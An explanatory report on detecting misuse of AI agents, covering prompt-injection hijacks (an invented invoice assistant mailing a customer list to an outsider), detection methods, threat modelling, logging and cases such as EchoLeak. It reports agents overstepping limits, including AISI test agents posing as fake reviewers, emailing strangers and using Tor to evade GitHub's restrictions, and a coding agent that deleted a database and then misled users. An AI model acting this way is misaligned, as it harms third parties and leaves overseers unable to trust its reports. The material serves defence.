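# Detecting misuse of AI agents and explaining the alerts: intrusion detection for agentic systems

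## Agents, intrusion detection and explanation: the basic concepts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a mail client, a file store or a payment system, and reading what those tools return. Intrusion detection means monitoring events in a computer system for signs that someone is breaking its security rules or is about to. It is relevant to agents because they now hold credentials that let them read mail and move money. An outsider can redirect an agent through text it reads, its user can turn it against other people, and it can exceed its authority with no attacker involved. Detection software can watch for all three, but many of its alerts go to a person who has to decide what to do and usually wants to know why the alert fired and what the agent was doing.

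### The agent loop

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) defines an agent as a system built around a language model that takes in material from its environment, plans and carries out a series of actions, calls external tools, and updates its state or memory according to the results. This definition excludes chatbots that only converse. Most engineers still follow the pattern introduced by ReAct, an early agent framework, in which the agent repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation.

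An ordinary program runs the cycle. It assembles one text from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model continues this text, and the continuation may contain a tool call, which is a tool's name and some arguments. The program executes the call and appends the result, called the observation, to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until it produces a final answer instead of another call. The ordered record of calls, arguments and observations is the session's trace.

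An example office assistant has five tools: `read_mail`, `search_files`, `read_file`, `pay_invoice` and `send_mail`. Its user asks it to pay this month's invoices. The table compares a harmless session with one in which a supplier's PDF contains planted text. The company, suppliers and figures are invented.

| Step | Harmless trace | Hijacked trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_mail` finds two messages with invoices attached | The same |
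| 2 | `read_file` on Northgate's PDF returns an invoice for €1,840 | The same |
| 3 | `pay_invoice` pays Northgate €1,840 | The same |
| 4 | `read_file` on Halden's PDF returns an invoice for €620 | `read_file` on Halden's PDF returns an invoice for €620 and a request to mail the customer list to an outside address |
| 5 | `pay_invoice` pays Halden €620 | `search_files` looks for the customer list |
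| 6 | `send_mail` sends the user a summary | `read_file` opens the list, with 2,300 names |
| 7 | | `send_mail` sends the list to the outside address |
| 8 | | `pay_invoice` pays Halden €620 |
| 9 | | `send_mail` sends the user a summary |

The hijacked agent still pays both suppliers and reports back, so a user who checks only the result sees a finished job. No single call looks strange either, because people do search for customer lists and email files to outsiders. The signs of the hijack are the combination of calls, the recipient's address, and the fact that the user asked for neither the search nor the email. A hijack is a session in which planted instructions made the agent act for an outsider.

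Research so far has focused more on the planted text than on steps 5 to 7. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 66% dealt with weaknesses in what an agent takes in, such as prompt injection. Only 4.7% dealt with weaknesses in what it does, such as tool misuse. They think this balance doesn't match the real risk, because the harm comes when the agent acts.

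### Why text from a stranger can work as an instruction

The planted request in Halden's PDF is an indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone with no direct access to the agent tries to redirect it by placing instructions in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

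Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. No similar fix is available for language models, because the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a PDF all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), which the model uses only to predict the next token. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) also attributes the problem to the architecture, in which the same layers process trusted and untrusted text with no hard boundary between them.

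Developers try to mark the difference by labeling each stretch of text with a role (system, user, tool), putting delimiters around documents, and adding warnings in plain language. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation of why the labels are weak. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role label a piece of text carried. The training text was identical under every label, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label itself. The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation with the labels removed, and again with all of it, including the model's own reasoning and answers, labelled as the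 user's text. In both cases, a passage written in the style of one role registered as that role, whatever its label. This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Agents do not follow every instruction they read. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of runs on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. Better-disguised text succeeded in more than half. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may resist better, but a low success rate for familiar attacks does not guarantee that other attacks will fail. David C doubts that the problem will ever be completely fixed. He describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy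 of classical computer security, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. He advises limiting what a confused agent could do and logging enough of its inputs, outputs and tool use to spot suspicious activity.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not protect an agent from false data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and points out that false data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Suppose Halden's PDF contained no planted request, only an invoice for €6,200 when the company owed €620. The assistant would do what its user had asked and pay ten times the amount owed, and a filter that looked only for instructions in the PDF would not detect the problem.

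### Three ways to detect an intrusion

Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, trace the term "intrusion detection" to a paper by James Anderson in the early 1980s, and credit Dorothy Denning with the first functional system a few years later. Denning's model, published in 1987, rests on the premise that someone who exploits a system will use it abnormally. The system keeps audit records of what each user does to each file or program, builds statistical profiles of normal behaviour from them, and flags activity that departs from those profiles. Many later systems could build on the model because it isn't tied to a particular machine or weakness. It also adapts easily to AI agents if the agent replaces the user and tool calls replace the audit records.

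A convenient source for the vocabulary that developed afterwards is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for NIST, the US standards agency. The guide is old, but its basic distinctions have lasted better than the products it describes. NIST retired a 2012 draft revision in July 2022, saying that the comments it had received no longer applied to the relevant threats.

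Signature detection compares events with a list of known bad patterns. For the office assistant, a signature might be an email address used in an earlier theft or a phrase from a known injection. The method is simple and very effective against threats already on the list, but small variations defeat it. In Scarfone and Mell's example, a signature for an attachment called "freepics.exe" misses "freepics2.exe", and natural language can vary far more than file names. Basic signature matching also examines one event at a time without keeping a record of earlier ones, so it is poorly suited to a trace like the hijacked one, where the evidence is mostly in how the steps combine. Some older literature calls this method "misuse detection", a term that Scarfone and Mell avoid because it implies that only signatures can detect misuse.

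Anomaly detection developed from Denning's profiles. It learns a baseline from a period of normal activity and raises an alert on significant departures. If the assistant has never opened a customer file while paying invoices, steps 5 to 7 stand out, even if nobody has seen this attack before. Anomaly detection can also raise false alarms. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it will probably set off an alert when it does. An assistant that mails the customer list to an auditor once a year would cause the same problem. The detector can also miss attacks, because any attack that takes place during the training period becomes part of the baseline.

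Specification-based detection replaces the learned baseline with a written statement of what a program may do. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* proposed writing a security specification for each program and monitoring its execution through audit trails. Unix programs that ran with special privileges contained many subtle vulnerabilities, and signature methods required someone to know each one beforehand. A specification for the invoice task might permit `send_mail` only to addresses inside the company. Step 7 breaks that rule, which someone could write without knowing about prompt injection.

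But someone has to write these rules and update them as the assistant's duties change. An attack that follows the rules also goes undetected. For example, the inflated invoice is a permitted payment to a permitted supplier, unless the specification also requires each amount to match a purchase order. Scarfone and Mell find the same limit in stateful protocol analysis, a closely related method that checks traffic against models of how a communication protocol should run. They explain that it cannot detect attacks that stay within the expected behaviour, and note that most products combine several methods.

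Intrusion detection systems also differ in where they watch. Network monitoring inspects traffic between machines. Host monitoring works on a single machine and can see its logs, its running processes and the files that programs open or change. Encryption has long been a reason to prefer host monitoring. Chari and Cheng (2003) observed in *BlueBox* that network monitors could no longer read a significant portion of internet traffic. In the invoice example, a network sensor might register only an encrypted connection to the company's usual mail server, as on any other day, while the program that executes the tool calls has access to the recipient, the attachment and the preceding steps. Monitoring an agent's trace is therefore closer to host monitoring, although a network sensor can still catch connections that never appear in the trace.

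### What happens to an alert, and how to count mistakes

An alert is a notification that a detector has observed something important. It typically contains only basic information, so the recipient has to go back to the system for the rest. In larger organisations the recipient is an analyst in a security operations centre, the team that runs the organisation's security tools and investigates what they detect. According to Neupane and colleagues, analysts respond to alerts by escalating them, mitigating attacks, gathering intelligence and carrying out forensic analysis. But first they have to determine whether the alert is real. An analyst who received an alert on step 7 would want to see the rest of the trace, find out who owns the outside address, and ask the user whether the mail was intended. If it was not, the analyst would need to stop the agent, preserve the evidence and find out whether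 other agents have read the same PDF.

Four quantities describe how well a detector serves this team. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. The attack rate, also called prevalence or the base rate, is the share of all sessions that are attacks. It is a property of the environment, so changing the detector does not alter it.

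It is easy to mix up the false-positive rate and precision, so some invented numbers may help. Say the company runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month and 20 of them are hijacks, an attack rate of 0.2%. The detector raises an alert on 18 of the 20, so its recall is 90%. It also raises an alert on 100 of the 9,980 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of about 1%. That sounds excellent, yet the analysts receive 118 alerts of which 18 are real, and precision is about 15%. (The general formula belongs with the testing of detectors.)

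No setting eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms. Scarfone and Mell observe that reducing missed attacks usually increases false alarms, and that many organisations accept the extra false alarms and the analyst time needed to review them. An explanation that lets an analyst dismiss a false alarm in one minute instead of twenty would make this trade-off easier to accept, provided that the explanation is correct.

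### Two questions under one word

"Explainability" in this field covers two different questions: why the detector raised an alert and why the agent acted as it did.

Most research on explainable intrusion detection tries to explain the detector. Scarfone and Mell reported in 2007 that analysts often struggled to work out why an anomaly detector had raised a particular alert, and deep learning has made this harder. Neupane and colleagues describe detectors that predict accurately but give analysts no justification. The usual remedy is an attribution, produced by methods such as SHAP or LIME, which assigns each input a share of the score. For step 7, it might assign most of the score to the unfamiliar address and the rest to the size of the attachment.

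The question about the agent also has a long history. One definition of explainable AI that Neupane and colleagues collect comes from work on explaining the behaviour of AI-controlled entities. It requires a chain of reasoning from the user's order to the resulting behaviour. In the hijacked session, that chain breaks at step 4, where the PDF supplies an order the user never gave.

Answering one question can leave the other unanswered. If the user had asked the assistant to mail the customer list to a new auditor, the detector could have raised the same alert, and the attribution could have highlighted the same unfamiliar address and large attachment. The attribution would correctly explain the detector's output in both sessions, but it would not help the analyst tell the theft from the legitimate request. To do that, the analyst needs to know where the agent's instruction came from.

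A detector that reads the agent's own internal state can be better at spotting attacks that the agent ignores than those it follows, or the reverse. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, stress that a model can fail to recognise an injection that is present, and can also recognise one and still obey it. They tested five detection methods on two open-weight models, measuring the chance that each method scores a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the Qwen model, a method trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones reached 0.898 for attacks that the model had ignored but only 0.637 for attacks that it had followed. A method that measures how far the model's attention drifts from the user's instruction reached 0.691 for ignored attacks and 0.949 for followed ones. The results come from one structured test set and adapted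 versions of the methods, but the pattern was the same on both models.

Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It covered 634 turns in which an injection was present and a probe had flagged it. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to guard against it. So even when an analyst knows that the detector was right about the injection and that the agent noticed it, the analyst may still have to check the trace to see whether the agent followed it.

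## Writing the threat model: who can misuse an agent, and how it would show

A threat model is a written account of how a system could cause harm. It lists what the system holds that is worth attacking, who might attack it, how they would do it, and what would result. For intrusion detection, it must also list the evidence that each kind of misuse would leave in the log. If a kind of misuse would leave no evidence there, a detector that reads the log can't catch it, and it is better to learn this before deploying the agent. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* advises organisations to do threat modelling before they deploy any agent, and to keep an inventory of agents, tools, data and identities.

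### The procedure

The threat model starts with a list of assets, tools and credentials. The office assistant can reach the company's money, customer list and mail. Three of its tools (`read_mail`, `search_files` and `read_file`) only bring information in, while `pay_invoice` and `send_mail` change something outside the session. Credentials need their own entry because a login often permits more than the task requires. If the assistant signs in to the file store as its user, it can open everything the user can, including files unrelated to invoices. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent when a task passes between them. An attacker who can send requests to the less privileged agent can then have it delete a private repository.

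The next step is to mark every channel through which untrusted text can enter. Mail, files and web pages are the obvious ones. Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does, are easier to overlook, and they may come from an outside supplier who can change them in an update. Untrusted text can also enter through messages from other agents and through memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the long-term memory and influenced the model's behaviour weeks later. An analyst who looked only at the session where the harm occurred would not find the cause.

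It also helps to write down what the threat model assumes can be trusted. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, treats every tool result as untrusted but treats the user's request, the tool descriptions and the program that executes the calls as trusted. These assumptions suit the office assistant if the company wrote all five tools itself, but not an agent that loads tools from strangers.

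The entry then names the adversary and notes what that person can and cannot do. An outsider can put text in a PDF but cannot edit the user's request. This outsider could be Halden or anyone able to send a convincing invoice in Halden's name. A user can make any request and already has legitimate access. Overreach has no adversary, so the entry describes the task and the circumstances that might lead the agent to exceed it, such as a refused payment.

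A threat model should name a concrete harm, such as "an outsider obtains 2,300 customer names", rather than a method such as "prompt injection". *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts an attack as successful only if it produces an external effect that the user did not authorise. Reading the planted text does not count, nor does proposing a call that a control then rejects. By this standard, the harm in the hijacked invoice session occurs at step 7, when the assistant mails the list. A detector should raise an alert before then. The search at step 5 does no damage by itself, but an alert there would give someone a chance to stop the mail.

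The last step is to state what sign of the misuse would appear in the log, then check that the log records it. Suppose the sign of the theft is that the recipient's address first appeared in a supplier's PDF. A log that keeps only tool names and times would not show this, so the company would have to change the log or choose another sign.

### Three cases and their evidence

A `send_mail` call with the customer list attached could result from a hijack, operator misuse or overreach. The three cases differ in the context surrounding the call.

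In a hijack, the user's request is innocent, and the evidence is an instruction in something the agent read that matches the harmful action.

Operator misuse is a user's deliberate use of an agent to harm others. The agent's actions may match the request perfectly, and a detector that looks for departures from the user's wishes will then find nothing. The evidence lies in the request, in the people or systems it targets, and in the user's other sessions, since one request may contain only a harmless-looking part of the plan. An example is the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which the attackers directed Anthropic's coding agent at targets around the world.

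In overreach, the request is innocent and no planted text asks for the action. The evidence is that the agent did more than the task needed, often after an obstacle such as an error or a missing permission. This diagnosis depends on a complete log, because an unrecorded injection would look the same.

### Using information and gaining authority

An agent has to act on what it reads, so a detector cannot treat every influence from a document as an attack. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent gets the file's identifier from a search and has to use it in the next call. This is runtime instantiation, in which retrieved information fills in the details of something the user has already authorised. If the search result also contains a request to send a copy to an outsider and the agent complies,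 the retrieved text has added a recipient the user never approved, which the paper calls authority expansion.

Its formal version separates two properties of a tool call *c*. The call is *induced* by an observation if that observation helped to produce it. It is *permitted* if the user's request and the legitimate steps taken so far give the agent authority to make it. Being induced does not make a call permitted, and a violation occurs when

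executed(*c*) and not permitted(*c*).

In the invoice session, Halden's PDF leads the agent both to pay €620 and to mail the customer list. The user's request permits only the payment. A detector that checked only whether the PDF had influenced a call would flag both.

If Halden's PDF gives a new bank account, the case is harder to sort, because an account number looks like a detail of an authorised payment but changing it can change who receives the money. Under the paper's principle, observations may supply objects and identifiers but may not independently add targets or recipients. To apply this, the company needs a source other than the PDF for Halden's account, such as its own supplier records. The inflated invoice for €6,200 poses a similar problem.

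The paper also requires an induced action to stay linked to its origin. An outside address that enters through a PDF at step 4 is still traced to that PDF at step 7, even if the agent has repeated it several times in between. Otherwise, repetition alone could make a stranger's address look like an established contact. A control built on these principles kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63% in the four main test settings, while the agents still completed a competitive share of their tasks. The tests covered only indirect prompt injection. Because the control treats the user's request as the root of all authority, it has no basis for blocking harm that the user requests.

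### EchoLeak, a hijack in a commercial product

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" attack of its kind, meaning the victim did not have to open or click on anything.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the EchoLeak attack into four parts: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a route by which a request could leave the system. Together these caused Copilot to retrieve data from outside the malicious email and encode it in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US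 National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers, so EchoLeak shows that a widely sold product could be hijacked, but not how often criminals attempt this.

For a threat model, the useful detail is how the data leaves. The office assistant has an obvious route in `send_mail`, but EchoLeak used a web request, which a list of "sending" tools could easily omit. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, a crafted email led the agent to look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and send it to the attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's service and not from the user's computer, so the theft might not appear in the browser's records or in even good monitoring of the company's own machines. A company whose agent runs on a provider's service should find out before deployment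 which records the provider keeps and whether it will share them.

### Overreach in 122 test runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a serious case of overreach in AISI's own work. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks where agents had to solve security challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations.

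Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one such action, although most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Willison (2026) reproduces the technical report's timeline of the worst run. The agent searched GitHub and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and emailed the maintainers under invented identities. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

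No one had told the agents to deceive anybody or instructed them not to. AISI says that forbidding it had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but agents sometimes overreached even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI remains unsure to what extent they understood that the targets were real. Willison considers the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters, and he is right that this setup made it much more likely. The figures are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same, but they show that an agent can run a deception campaign against strangers as a means to an ordinary goal.

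The agent's actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not find out until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped all the runs within an hour. No monitoring checked the evaluation itself for actions outside its scope, such as creating accounts or emailing strangers. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

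The runs also produced a channel between agents that few threat models would have included. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so one agent's overreach became untrusted input for others.

In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, because the agents used access they already had. He contrasts it with a containment failure such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where agents defeated the controls meant to isolate them. A detector that watches only for attempts to escape a sandbox would have missed AISI's case. Bhushan recommends that authority narrow each time one agent or program passes work to another, and that logs record the person, the agent and the executing program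 separately rather than as one service account.

### The OWASP Top 10, sorted by case

OWASP, a nonprofit-led community that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, crediting more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The table groups the ten categories by the cases above, but this grouping is not OWASP's. The definitions condense those in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* and in Sotiropoulos's slides, which also supply the examples.

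| Case | Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Planted instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| Hijack | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | A third-party tool, plugin or agent is malicious or compromised | A GitHub tool returns output that leads the agent to take unintended actions |
| Hijack | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Planted material in stored context biases later actions | The attack on Gemini's memory |
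| Hijack | Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | A fake agent joins a network using a copied description |
| Hijack | Human–agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that the agent called verified |
| Hijack or overreach | Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way | An agent told to clear old items deletes valid records |
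| Hijack or overreach | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The agent acts with credentials that exceed its task | The leaked GitHub token |
| Hijack or overreach | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | The agent runs unsafe code | The Auto-GPT agent runs a script from an attacker's web page |
| Hijack or overreach | Cascading failures (ASI08) | One fault spreads through connected agents | A security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack and other agents shut systems down |
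| Overreach | Rogue agents (ASI10) | The agent drifts from its purpose, or an attacker compromises it | Replit's coding agent deletes a production database |

No category in the list centres on operator misuse. ASI03 would cover a dishonest user who exploits an agent's excess privileges, but no entry covers someone who directs a working agent against a third party. The omission is understandable in guidance for organisations that want to protect their own agents. A company that used the list as its whole threat model would miss this kind of misuse.

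The categories also overlap. The theft through Halden's PDF is a goal hijack that leads to tool misuse, so two teams could file the same incident differently and produce incompatible statistics. A company also can't tell from the list alone which categories apply to it, though Sotiropoulos offers some guidance. For an assistant inside a vendor's product, he emphasises goal hijack, memory poisoning and trust exploitation. For a single agent built in-house, he adds tool misuse, privilege abuse, code execution and rogue behaviour. Forged messages become a priority once several agents work together. For detection in general, he advises watching for drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, but each company still has to work out what those would look like in its own logs.

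In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe human–agent trust exploitation as a problem of "confident, polished explanations" that lead people to approve harmful actions. An analyst who asks a hijacked agent why it sent an email may get an answer shaped by the same planted text that hijacked it. An agent's account can also mislead when there is no attacker. In the Replit case, according to Sotiropoulos, the agent gave misleading answers after deleting the database instead of reporting what it had done. The threat model should therefore treat the agent's own account as a claim to check against the trace.

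### How MITRE ATLAS differs

The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS follows the attacker's progress, whereas OWASP sorts risks by what goes wrong. The July 2026 edition of MITRE ATLAS (2026) groups specific techniques under 16 tactics, which are goals such as initial access, collection and exfiltration. In the invoice theft, the PDF provides initial access, reading the customer list is collection, and mailing it is exfiltration. Laying out an attack this way shows the defender several places to put a detector and which of them come before the harm.

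ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team with little time can start with the realized techniques. A threat model that cites ATLAS should give the version, because the catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that included a major expansion on agents and language models, and a move to monthly releases.

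ATLAS fits overreach poorly because each of its tactics describes something an adversary is trying to do. Operator misuse fits more naturally in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems, but Anthropic found that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent carrying out most of an operation, which is what made the 2025 espionage campaign unusual. The campaign used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers, although Anthropic's own method gave it the maximum risk score.

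### The threat model for the invoice assistant

The table applies the procedure to the office assistant. The threats and details are invented, and a real model would have more rows.

| Threat | Channel | Harm | Observable sign | Candidate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack: planted text asks for the customer list | Supplier's PDF | An outsider obtains 2,300 names | The assistant opens the list during an invoice task, then mails an address that first appeared in the PDF | Rule on new outside recipients; baseline of tool sequences; language-model monitor |
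| Hijack: a changed tool description tells the agent to copy mail to an outsider | Update from a mail-tool vendor | An outsider reads company mail | The description differs from the approved version; messages have an extra recipient | Comparison with the approved version; rule on recipients |
| False data: wrong amount or bank account | Supplier's PDF | The company overpays or pays a thief | The payment does not match the purchase order or supplier record | Rule that checks payments against company records |
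| Operator misuse: an employee has the assistant send customers false payment demands | The user's own request | Customers lose money | The request asks for deception; many similar messages go to customers | Classifier on requests; review across the user's sessions |
| Overreach: the assistant splits a refused payment to stay under an approval limit | None; a refusal comes first | A spending control fails | Several smaller payments add up to the refused amount, and no text asked for them | Rule on the total paid per invoice; language-model monitor |

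The false invoice has its own row because it fits none of the three cases. An outsider causes the harm without planting an instruction. It is also one of the easier threats to detect if the company has accurate purchase orders and supplier records, because the check compares two numbers and nobody has to judge whether a passage of text is malicious.

Every sign in the table can also have an innocent cause. A new auditor needs the customer list, a vendor improves a tool description, a supplier changes banks, the company sends real payment reminders, or a manager approves payment in instalments. Listing these causes next to the threats gives the team its first hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks, for testing the detectors. It also shows what else the log must contain. For example, an analyst would need to see the manager's approval as well as the payments to tell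 instalments from evasion. Attackers can adapt to a detector once they learn how it works, so the absence of a listed sign does not prove that a session was harmless.

The company should revise the table whenever it adds a tool, opens a new channel or replaces the model. The revision is easy to forget after replacing the model because the assistant's permissions stay the same, but a more capable model may use them in ways the old one never did.

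## Recording what the agent does

A detector can use the signs in the threat model only if the log contains them, and ordinary software logs often don't. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to move an appointment but keep the old one until the agent has confirmed a new slot. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then fails to find another. Every tool call can still return a success code, so a conventional log may contain nothing abnormal. Finding the mistake requires comparing the order of the calls with the user's request. All nine calls in the hijacked invoice session also succeed.

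### The fields of a record

The table lists the fields that a record of one tool call needs. The values are invented and illustrate step 7 of the hijacked session, where the assistant mails the customer list.

| Field | Question it answers | Value at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When did the call happen? | 5 October 2026, 09:14:32 UTC |
| Session and step | Where does it belong in the trace? | Session 4471, step 7 |
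| Parent step | Which operation started it? | The model's seventh turn in session 4471 |
| User | On whose behalf was the agent acting? | Employee 207, accounts department |
| Agent identity | Which agent made the call? | `invoice-assistant`, copy 3 |
| Model and prompt version | Which model and standing instructions produced it? | Model release of 1 September, prompt version 14 |
| Tool | What kind of action was it? | `send_mail` |
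| Arguments | What exactly did the agent ask the tool to do? | Send `customers.xlsx` to `records@outside.example` |
| Observation | What did the tool return? | "Message accepted for delivery" |
| Source of each piece of text | Where did the details come from? | Address: Halden's PDF, step 4. Attachment: file store, step 6 |
| Policy decision | Which rule or person allowed the call? | Rule 12, which permits mail to any address |

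The policy decision needs its own field because a blocked call never reaches the tool, so the tool returns no observation to record. Without this field, the log would omit blocked attempts, which are often the earliest warning. The version fields let an analyst check whether a change in behaviour began when the company replaced the model or edited its instructions.

Someone reading the record later also has to be able to interpret the arguments. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor on recorded workplace tasks. The monitor used rules to choose which actions a language model should check. The rules skipped two browser clicks in unsafe runs because the recordings identified each click by an element number instead of the text of the button or link.

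The source field is the hardest to fill in. The program that runs the agent can label each observation with its origin when it arrives, then search later arguments for the same text. This works for an email address, which the agent has to copy exactly. If the model paraphrases a document or combines two, the search may find no match, and any link back to the source is then a judgement. The record should keep exact matches separate from judgements.

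Wang and colleagues ran 32 small tasks, in areas such as order processing, three times each. They recorded the agent's messages, tool calls, observations and errors, along with snapshots of its state, and deliberately introduced a faulty decision in 72 of the 96 runs. A detector using the full record found all 72 and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs. This suggests that a detailed record can support accurate detection, but every version of the experiment used the same record, so the results don't show how much worse the detector would have done with a less detailed log.

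### What a missing field hides

Suppose the company's log has every field except the observations and the sources that depend on them. Step 4 then looks identical in the harmless and hijacked sessions, because `read_file` opens Halden's PDF and succeeds in both. The search for the customer list still looks odd, but the log doesn't show where the outside address came from. A rule that flags addresses first seen in a supplier's document therefore can't work, and an analyst can't tell a hijack from overreach. The company also can't search for other sessions that read the same planted text. Logging a link to the PDF instead of its contents is unreliable if someone could later change or delete the file.

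Losing the user's identity does less harm when an agent is hijacked, since the evidence is inside the session, but it could completely hide misuse by the person operating the agent. For example, an employee might have the assistant send false payment demands to 40 customers, one per session, each looking like a genuine reminder. If the log attributes every session to the assistant's service account, nobody can see that the same person requested all 40. An analyst investigating a mailed customer list also couldn't check whether the person who asked for it had the right to share it.

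### Three places to record from

A company can record an agent's activity in the framework that runs it, at a gateway that handles its tool calls, or at the operating system and network level.

| Vantage point | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, the model's inputs and outputs, local tools and planning steps | Actions by a script that the agent starts; anything the developers did not set it up to record |
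| Gateway | Each call that passes through it, with arguments, results and policy decisions | Calls that take another route; the planning and local work between calls |
| Operating system or network | Processes, opened files and connections, whether or not a tool call caused them | The user's request, the meaning of the action and often the contents of encrypted traffic |

In a post for TrueFoundry, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) accepts that a gateway like the one the company sells cannot provide a complete trace. This limit follows from the gateway's position in the system.

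For the office assistant, the framework and gateway together would cover nearly everything, as long as all five tools go through the gateway. An agent that can run code also needs monitoring at the operating-system level, because a script could open the customer file and upload it without another tool call. In the AISI tests, general security monitoring caught the agent's use of Tor.

The three records are much more useful if an analyst can join them. Each call should have a unique identifier that both the framework and the gateway log. The operating system usually doesn't record tool calls, so the analyst may have to match its events to calls by process and time, which is harder when many agents share one machine.

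### Checking the agent's account

The hijacked assistant's closing summary can report both payments truthfully and still omit the theft. The reasoning a model writes between tool calls can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues log that reasoning alongside the agent's operations and its exchanges with outside resources, but warn that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent. The logged reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent did than of what the model wrote.

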